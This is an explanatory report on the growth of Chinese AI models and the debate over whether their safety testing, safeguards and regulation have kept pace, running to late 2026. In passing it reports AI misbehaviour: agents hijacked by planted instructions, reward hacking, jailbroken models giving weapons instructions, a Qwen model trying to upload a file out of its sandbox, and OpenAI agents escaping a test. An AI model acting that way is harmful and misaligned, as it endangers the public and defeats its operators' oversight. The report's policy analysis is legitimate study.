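# China's AI capability growth and its safety and security risks, 2025–2026

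## Chinese AI developers, their models and what safety work means

Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of them let anyone download at least some of their models. These are mainly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce language and computer code, and which increasingly operate other software for users. The industry took its present shape quickly. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training such models, and a month later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, a model that the American company Meta let others download (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its quality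 and low cost surprised investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before in US stock market history.

### The developers

Four of the main developers are technology giants that were established in other businesses first. Alibaba, an e-commerce group that is also China's leading cloud provider, renting out computing power over the internet, makes the Qwen models. Tencent runs the messaging platform WeChat and makes the Hunyuan series, the newest of which is Hy4. Baidu, best known for its search engine, makes ERNIE. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes the Seed models and the chatbot Doubao, which Fortune China (2026) describes as the most widely used AI app in the country.

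Five others are start-ups. DeepSeek came out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and names its models with letters and numbers, such as V4 and R1. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Former engineers of the surveillance firm SenseTime founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. MiniMax's flagship models carry the letter M. StepFun makes the Step family, according to the blog youngju.dev (2026). Chinese media and investors count all of these except DeepSeek among the "AI tigers", a label that Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* explains.

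The two groups overlap in ownership, since Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot and Z.ai, but they differ a good deal in what they can afford. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Z.ai had lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) in a year on revenue of 724 million yuan.

### Why most of them release open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model works. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the weights. One example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a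 phone. Politicians and companies often call all of these models "open source", but an open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its code and training data, as Lim and Wen (2026) point out in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*, and few developers anywhere release all of this.

The usual explanation for why Chinese developers give away expensive models starts with their limited supply of chips. Training a model takes a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, whereas serving it takes more chips with every new user. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, thinks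 the plan made sense because other companies would host the model on their own machines and Moonshot could go on selling subscriptions and direct access. The Fortune commentary *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (2026) goes further and treats open release as something US policy forced on Chinese firms.

Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, reject the idea that chip scarcity explains why Chinese firms open their models. If it did, they argue, the firms with the fewest chips would open their models and the firms with the most would close them. Yet Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, had released more open models than anyone. Meta also opened its models, though it faced no export controls. This is a good argument that scarcity isn't the whole explanation, but a weaker one that scarcity wasn't Moonshot's reason. Alibaba has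 also become a weaker example since November 2026, when it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

Companies, especially young ones, also release open models to attract attention. A free model can make an obscure laboratory famous, which helps it to hire and raise money, though it may not recover what it spent on training. In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi was still closed, the company's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that opening a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards were the ones who might do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had opened Kimi K2, and Yang described the choice as part conviction and part market tactics. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, cites technicians at Moonshot who said that the research team favoured openness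 while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed model. Once several good models were free, rivals came under pressure to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models until the company opened ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025.

A free model also advertises a cloud provider's services. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models raise demand for AI, and therefore for the computing power Alibaba sells. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the 34% growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue in the September 2025 quarter to developers who build on Qwen. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so they work with outside computing providers. DeepSeek has also reportedly installed its models on the premises of public bodies. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed and competes on the design of its apps.

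The Chinese state encourages open-source AI. Its 2017 AI development plan promoted open-source platforms, as did later national plans, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping pledged China's commitment to open-source models at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. But Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that government help has mostly meant favourable conditions, such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure, rather than subsidies for open models. They also warn that the support could end. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are deliberately weaker at hacking.

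### Terms for capability, agents and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching some level on a measure and a Chinese model matching it, and it can differ between measures. For example, the research group Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

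An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code interpreter or web browser, to carry out a multi-step task under limited human direction. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to repair software that fails an automatic test. The agent would read the code, edit it and rerun the test until it passes. If the agent deleted the test instead, that would be reward hacking, which means scoring well by an unintended route instead of doing the task as meant. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent obeys them. For instance, a comment in the code might tell the agent to post the company's passwords online.

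Developers train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that might, for instance, have no internet connection. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. One example would be an agent that copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators shut down the original. Escaping a sandbox is not necessarily loss of control, because the testers may still be able to stop the agent.

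Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, that keep a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. For example, a model with working safeguards refuses a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel.

Refusals show little about what a model could do without them, and people who download open weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Dangerous-capability tests therefore check whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or act outside human control. In one such test, the model receives a flawed program and tries to write a working attack. A safety disclosure is a published safety-test result for a named model, such as Hy4's score on a test of designing biology experiments,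 which Tencent published. A company's assurance that it tests all its models thoroughly does not count as a safety disclosure.

### Four meanings of *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers tend to use "AI safety" for preventing an AI system from causing harm and "AI security" for protecting the system from attack. Sixth Tone notes that Chinese policy documents and industry papers are sometimes unclear about which sense applies. A regulator or company writing about AI *anquan* may mean any of four things.

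Political content control is prominent in China's standards for chatbots. CSET, which translated the draft national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, describes its main purpose as stopping AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's named some. Under the sample test questions for the Chinese standards, an evasive answer here counts as safe, though most foreign testers would call it censorship.

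*Anquan* also means data and network security, or protecting models, user data and computer systems from theft or intrusion. The AI company Cohere raised such a concern in October 2026, when it said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

Safety work can also mean preventing people from misusing models, such as a terrorist group learning from one how to make a weapon. China's cybersecurity standards committee included this danger in a governance framework it issued in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the framework's passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement of the problem.

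The same framework discusses loss of control, the remaining and least settled sense of safety work. Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank ranks the loss-of-control risks of highly general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks they are unlikely in the near term.

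Foreign observers disagree about how much agreement the shared vocabulary reflects. In December 2024 major Chinese developers signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw as a sign of surprising consensus with Western companies on safeguards against catastrophe. The China Media Project objects that the pledge probably puts political security first, because 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to the content standards. That overlap does not prove the point, since a company can both filter political content and test for weapons knowledge. But it does make a Chinese company's claim to have done *anquan* work hard to assess without knowing which kind of work it did.

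### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates China's internet, and companies must file a model with it before launching the model there. According to the China Media Project, the CAC is directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes technical standards and the governance framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state think tank that runs safety evaluations of Chinese models.

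Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that has published its own tests for severe risks. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an AI safety group that first met in March 2026 and has a CAICT official among its vice-chairs, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, helped the laboratory with its risk work and runs a monitoring platform that evaluates models independently of their developers.

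Two foreign government bodies also test Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main centre for AI testing. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work and is the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks.

The capability of Chinese AI models can be roughly measured by how far they lag behind US models. Safety can be measured in several ways: by what developers disclose, how often jailbreaks succeed, how many incidents occur or what the rules require. These measures can give different results, and a country could do well on one sense of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and badly on another. Whether safety practice in China has kept pace with capability may therefore depend on the measure used.

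## Three views of whether safety has kept up with capability

People who study Chinese AI hold three main views on whether safety has kept up with capability. Critics say capability has outrun safety. Defenders of China's approach say the country manages the risk in its own way, through binding rules, technical standards and state testing. Others say the gap is worldwide, or that China hasn't reached it yet because US models are ahead. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "outrun" means.

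### Three meanings of "outrun"

A testing gap exists when developers test a model less than its capability warrants. For example, if a model can find and exploit flaws in real software, its developer ought to measure how far that ability goes before releasing the model. A developer that doesn't has a testing gap, even if all its rivals skip the measurement too. Outsiders find it hard to establish whether a gap exists, because a company can run tests and keep the results private.

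A safeguard gap exists when one developer's models comply with harmful requests, or can be hijacked, more easily than rival models of equal capability. If Chinese models trail US ones by six months, a fair comparison would set a new Chinese model beside a US model from six months earlier. The latest US model may have better safeguards simply because it is newer. Two countries could have no safeguard gap between them and still both produce models that are easy to misuse.

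A rules gap exists when the law lags behind the technology. Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but the rules do not cover later changes, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Reviewers might therefore approve a model that refuses to write malware but have no say if its developer changes it a month later. The United States has rules gaps too. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), points out that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees that the public will hear about AI incidents.

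The three gaps need not go together. A company might test its model thoroughly, publish nothing, and then release weights that anyone can modify to remove the refusals. That company would have no testing gap, though critics who knew only that it had published nothing might reasonably suspect one.

### View one: capability has outrun safety

The journalist Shakeel Hashim made a short version of this argument in December 2025, in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, after DeepSeek released its V3.2 model. In August 2026 a former State Department official who had led its AI diplomacy made a longer one, prompted by Moonshot's Kimi K3, in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Colville added an argument about secrecy in October. Put together, the case has four premises:

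1. Chinese models are approaching the level at which they could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
2. Chinese developers publish little safety testing, and their models' safeguards are weak for models this capable.
3. Chinese rules do not place heavier duties on a developer as its models become more capable.
4. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can take them back.

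If all four are true, a Chinese company could release a dangerous model before anyone outside the company knew it was dangerous, and no one could then undo the release.

Hashim inferred the first premise from US models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models were close to being able to help novices develop biological weapons. DeepSeek described V3.2 as only slightly behind the best US models, so Hashim reasoned that it could not be very far from the same point. Hashim thought V3.2 itself was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and conceded that there were few concrete cases of people using DeepSeek models to cause serious harm, but worried that a later model might cross the threshold without anyone checking.

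Some senior Chinese scientists share the general concern. In April 2026 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, met the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and others in London. The meeting's joint statement warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (summarised in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The warning concerned AI in general and did not single out Chinese models.

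For the second premise, Hashim pointed out that V3.2's system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests, mentioned no pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities. Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests without disclosing them, so the omission shows a lack of disclosure but only suggests a lack of testing. Colville describes opacity as an industry-wide problem. Many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers, who could otherwise inform the public.

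The Just Security article says more bluntly that US developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation, that Chinese developers do neither, and that no Chinese model would come close to passing a proper standard of trustworthiness. However, its proposed standard would count ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as a failing, alongside jailbreaks, hijacking and hidden backdoors. A model could therefore fail for repeating the Communist Party's account of Tiananmen Square, even though that has no bearing on whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

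Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a December 2025 issue of the China Media Project's newsletter, offers more direct evidence of a safeguard gap. Its researchers used a simple jailbreak to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax from DeepSeek's R1. They also jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts. The newsletter contrasts the five minutes its jailbreaks took with the seven hours UK government testers needed for some models, but the two groups used different methods, so the ratio means little. The comparison with ChatGPT is more informative because the researchers tried the same kind of prompt on ChatGPT and the Chinese models.

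Critics acknowledge that China regulates AI. Lingua Sinica calls the country "fixated" on regulation and asks why its models still trail on something as basic as resisting jailbreaks. One reason may be that the rules focus on political content and, according to Kyle Chan's *China is scared of AI* (2026), on social risks such as chatbots that foster emotional dependence. A company could fully meet such requirements without measuring whether its model can attack a power grid. Colville objects that the rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

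The premise about irreversibility is the least controversial of the four. Hashim's example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn from its official repository, but copies still circulate. According to the Just Security article, a ban likewise cannot remove copies of Kimi K3 from servers that already hold them. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and block the users responsible, but nobody can do this once others run the model on their own machines.

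The critics propose different remedies. Hashim calls for binding international agreements on AI safety, and worries that DeepSeek's silence will strengthen the position of Americans who want to cut corners themselves. The Just Security article recommends that the US government test Chinese models regularly, write standards and restrict models that fail. It argues that $60 million a year would give the government's testing centre a robust capacity for this work. It also proposes that the United States "degrade" China's AI developers by cutting off their access to advanced chips. That proposal rests on military and economic rivalry as well as on safety, and someone could accept all four premises and still reject it.

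### Zeng Yi's warning to Party officials

On 30 September 2026, Zeng Yi, one of China's best-known AI safety researchers, published a warning in Study Times, a newspaper that the Central Party School uses to educate Communist Party officials. Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government, and sits on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Zeng argued that nobody should develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, until they can guarantee that it is controllable.

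According to Colville's account of the article, Zeng compared the possible catastrophe to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Zeng wrote that such a moment is only a matter of time if the world keeps putting competition ahead of governance and hiding problems. Zeng cites the trouble that OpenAI and Anthropic have had in controlling their agents, and tells officials to prepare for a crisis instead of reacting after one. The recommendations include building security into AI from the start and keeping humans involved in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Zeng also asks for limits on how far AI enters daily life, a clear division of safety duties between government, industry, universities and the public, and internationally agreed red lines.

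Zeng had been saying similar things in prominent places for months. In February, China Daily published his interview with a People's Daily commentator in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that humans have a responsibility to control AI and that there has always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

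Zeng's article only partly supports the critics. Zeng writes that the most advanced AI is dangerous and that technological optimism is no protection, but uses American examples and does not accuse Chinese companies of neglecting safety. The article's appearance in a Party newspaper could equally suggest that the Party is listening, as defenders of China's approach would expect. Colville thinks that many of the ideas will be new to the officials who read them and may clash with commercial pressure. Tang Jie of Z.ai, for example, has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals.

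### View two: China manages the risk in its own way

The defenders' case is older than the current generation of models. In May 2024 Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI discussed it in an interview introduced with the claim that safety and governance were much more advanced in China than most people appreciated (Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024)). In late 2025 the journal Nature ran an article, excerpted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*, which urged other governments to join the global AI body that China had proposed. Kendra Schaefer, the head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast in October 2026 that China does take AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

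1. China's leaders recognise severe AI risks, including weapons misuse and loss of control.
2. Chinese developers already face binding rules and tests before release, and the state is adding standards for newer dangers.
3. The state has enough power over companies to stop a release that it considers too risky.
4. China can refuse foreign demands to slow down without neglecting safety, because those demands also serve its competitors.

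On this account, China would show that it takes safety seriously through government documents, compulsory reviews and, if necessary, orders to companies, so outsiders are wrong to look only for American signs of safety work, such as long public test reports and chief executives who warn of extinction.

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese leaders recognise the risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements by them, including a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, warned against AI becoming a "runaway wild horse", and Xi Jinping's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI is an American organisation known for its fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so it has little reason to flatter any government's safety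 record. AI Safety in China reports that a government white paper on arms control in November 2025 said the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses, were becoming more prominent.

Xi endorsed open-source AI in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, which People's Daily (2026) printed in full, but the second of his four proposals called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. He closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026), a Stanford researcher who edits the DigiChina Project, connects this emphasis on security to a formula Xi has used since 2014, in which development and security depend on each other. One of China's main regulations on generative AI also commits the state to give the two equal emphasis. Webster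 cites a caution from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment that "control" in such texts means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue. Xi's calls for control are therefore weaker evidence of concern about rogue AI than they appear to be in English.

Defenders can point to action as well as speeches. Besides the reviews before release, Chan notes, China has rules that require labels on AI-generated content and limit how humanlike chatbots can be. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's 2025 governance framework proposed that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* reports that China was also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety in September 2026. The framework is guidance, while a mandatory standard would bind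 companies, so the strength of this premise depends on which documents a defender cites.

In February 2025, leading Chinese AI policy experts and scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, according to The Wire China. Its first proposals included international cooperation to prevent substantial AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that companies made safety commitments in the same few months, and that frontier risks appeared in plans for technical standards.

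Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop a company from releasing a model's weights. The government evidently did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Defenders can argue that those releases resulted from a judgement about risk. Critics can reply that, without published tests, nobody outside the government knows how good that judgement was, or whether it took weapons and loss of control into account.

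Lingua Sinica's December 2025 newsletter, written partly in response to the Nature article, argued that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's standing. The 2017 national AI plan put international status first among the benefits and treated security and economic growth as secondary. The government also wants AI to reach 70% of society and the economy within two years, and provincial governments have a long record of ignoring safety rules to meet central targets. The newsletter's examples are environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and a self-driving test car that hit two pedestrians in Hunan a few months after its maker entered the business. These examples are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but AI model developers are fewer and more closely watched than the thousands of factories that broke pollution rules, so the state may find them easier to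 supervise.

### The dispute over slowing frontier development

The defenders' fourth premise became the centre of an international argument in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down until safeguards caught up. He predicted that, without an agreement to slow down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, which became known as "pacing the frontier", and more than a thousand people, most of them from Silicon Valley, signed a statement in favour, according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*.

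In his essay, Amodei wrote that a global AI slowdown would need Chinese cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. To prevent that lead, he wanted the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. To Beijing, this looked like a proposal to slow down together combined with a plan to keep China behind.

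Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An opinion piece in China Daily, another state outlet, called the proposal a self-serving bid for profit. That charge has some logic, since a slowdown combined with chip controls would protect the leading companies' position. But the safety argument could be right regardless of what Amodei stood to gain from it.

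President Trump also rejected the proposal. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Each government therefore had a reason to think a pause would help the other. Since the US government also refused, China's refusal is poor evidence that it neglects safety in particular.

The day before the foreign ministry's reply, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk. UDN's *紐時：中國情報首長示警AI威脅中共執政 川習會前設談判紅線*, which summarises a New York Times report, calls it the clearest and most detailed account so far by a senior Chinese official of how Beijing sees the dangers. Chen listed threats to Communist Party rule, attacks on critical infrastructure, leaks of sensitive information and sharper military competition, and named US models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as sources of risk. Henry Gao, a law professor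 at Singapore Management University, read the essay as a red line ahead of talks with Washington, and thinks Beijing treats AI safety as a contest between adversaries rather than a shared global problem. Chan saw the essay as a sign that Beijing was widening its attention from particular tools and flaws to the new risks of AI as a whole.

Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. That omission fits Chan's explanation of why Chinese companies would not join a slowdown. American developers fear that recursive self-improvement could soon speed AI progress beyond human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and believe a takeoff is a long way off, so they see a slowdown as only preserving the American lead.

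Refusing a pause has not ruled out cooperation on narrower matters. When Trump and Xi met later in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Xi told Trump that AI must remain under human control. Thorbecke also cites a case from earlier that month, in which researchers at Calif, a California security company, had used AI to build an attack that could take over a WeChat account in seconds with an incoming call. They told Tencent, which quickly fixed the flaw. Schaefer is less hopeful, and expects, based on Covid-19, that after a major incident inside China the government would close itself off and not share what had happened.

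### View three: the gap is worldwide, or not yet China's

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, made the best-known statement of this view to reporters in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. He suggested that US developers, with their massive computing power, might perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers could not. Chinese developers might therefore "need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though Xu added that China had to balance development with managing risk (The Standard). *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with Xu's premise.

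Webster gives a more cautious version that does not call for speeding up. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems produce extraordinary dangers, Americans will probably meet them first. Webster presents this as one possible reason why Chinese officials have tolerated open releases, and does not say that the officials are right. Other people make a related argument about shared causes. Kevin Xu, the founder of the US hedge fund Interconnected Capital, sees "more similarities than differences" between AI safety issues in the two countries, according to Digital Journal's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Their premises are these:

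1. US developers have more computing power and more capable models than Chinese developers.
2. New dangers appear first in the most capable models, and the gravest known incidents have involved US ones.
3. AI agents misbehave because of training methods that leading developers everywhere use.
4. A developer that is some months behind can see what goes wrong elsewhere and take precautions in time.

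The third premise supports the claim that the gap is worldwide, while the others support the claim that China hasn't reached it yet. People can hold both claims, but they point to different policies. If everyone's methods produce unreliable agents, Chinese developers have the same reason to be careful as American ones, but if the danger is still some way off, they have a reason to carry on.

Even critics supply evidence for the second premise. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Colville found no case in Chinese laboratories' technical papers of an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in someone else's systems. Colville warns against reading too much into this, because the laboratories and the Chinese leadership decide what to disclose. The lack of reported cases could mean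 that Chinese agents are safer, that they are less capable, or that incidents have not been made public.

The papers show that Chinese developers struggle with reward hacking, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of prolonged training towards an imperfect goal, not a fault that developers can patch. Thorbecke infers in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Chinese agents will probably cause serious trouble eventually, given how much the industry is investing in them. Thorbecke therefore rejects Xu's advice and argues that both countries should slow the race and let companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. By 1 December Thorbecke was writing in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

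The argument about followers depends on timing. In August 2026, Webster gave the common estimate in Silicon Valley as a six-month lag between US models reaching a level of capability and Chinese models reaching it. With that lag, if researchers discover a new danger two months after a US model first poses it, Chinese developers and officials have four months to respond. With a three-month lag, they would have one. If the danger took longer than the lag to discover, a Chinese company might release the weights of a model that posed it before the warning came.

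A follower also needs the leader to disclose its problems. Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found long-hidden flaws in widely used software, and at first gave access only to organisations it trusted. This gave others, including Chinese officials, a warning before such abilities became widely available. Webster suggests that such lessons might let officials require specific precautions while still allowing open releases. But warnings about US models don't cover dangers that arise first in China, for instance from weaker safeguards or the large number of people using agents there.

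Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese work on recursive self-improvement is further along than many Western observers realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, China may have less time to prepare for this danger than its lag on general capability tests suggests.

Xu's company, Huawei, also stands to gain from faster development because it is the main Chinese supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough of this equipment to meet existing demand, which weakens the suspicion that commercial interest shaped his remarks but does not remove it.

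### The factual questions that divide the views

How far Chinese models trail US ones matters to all sides, most of all in hacking and biology. A short lag in those fields would support the critics' first premise and leave a follower little time to react, while a long one would make Xu's position easier to defend.

It is also unclear what Chinese developers and state reviewers test without publishing the results. If these tests cover weapons and loss of control, the critics have found a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of testing. If they mostly check for political content, defenders cannot rely on them as evidence that China is managing the gravest risks.

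Tests that compare an open Chinese model with a closed American one cannot fully show whether Chinese models have weaker safeguards than US models of equal capability, because the results reflect both the developers' choices and the difference in openness. Comparing open Chinese models with open-weight models from other countries would help to separate the two effects.

The public record contains no grave Chinese AI incidents, which could mean that none have happened or that nobody has disclosed them. The argument that China has not yet met these dangers holds only if none have happened. Chinese laboratories' own papers cannot establish this, so the answer depends on what outside testers find and on whether people harmed by an incident could report it.

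The views also differ on whether the Chinese state would stop a dangerous release in time. Defenders and those who see advantages in following both assume that it could, and the commerce ministry's October 2026 proposal to ban exports of certain hacking tools suggests some willingness to act. Whether officials would recognise the danger before a company published a model's weights depends on what the rules require the company to tell them, and when.

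## How fast Chinese models have improved and how far they trail US ones

Chinese models have improved very quickly. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 25% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, when tested by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released seventeen months later, scored 75%. The size of the gap with US models is much harder to determine, because those models have also improved quickly. The best US score in CAISI's published results rose from 67% in December 2025 to 90% in July 2026.

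### Releases since January 2025

This table lists major Chinese model releases. The last column marks models whose developers published the weights after announcing the model.

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | Open |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | Open |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | Open |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | Open |
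| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Open |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 (17 July in some reports) | Open from 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | Open after a planned two-week delay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | Open from 4 November |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November 2026 | Closed |

By late 2025, Chinese models roughly matched US ones in exam-style mathematics but still trailed them in hacking. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on problems from a Stanford contest for high-school students, against 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, K2 Thinking scored 40%, no better than DeepSeek's earlier V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73%. CAISI considered K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

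In 2026, releases came faster and rankings became less stable. Scientific American reported that Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests but trailed Claude Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

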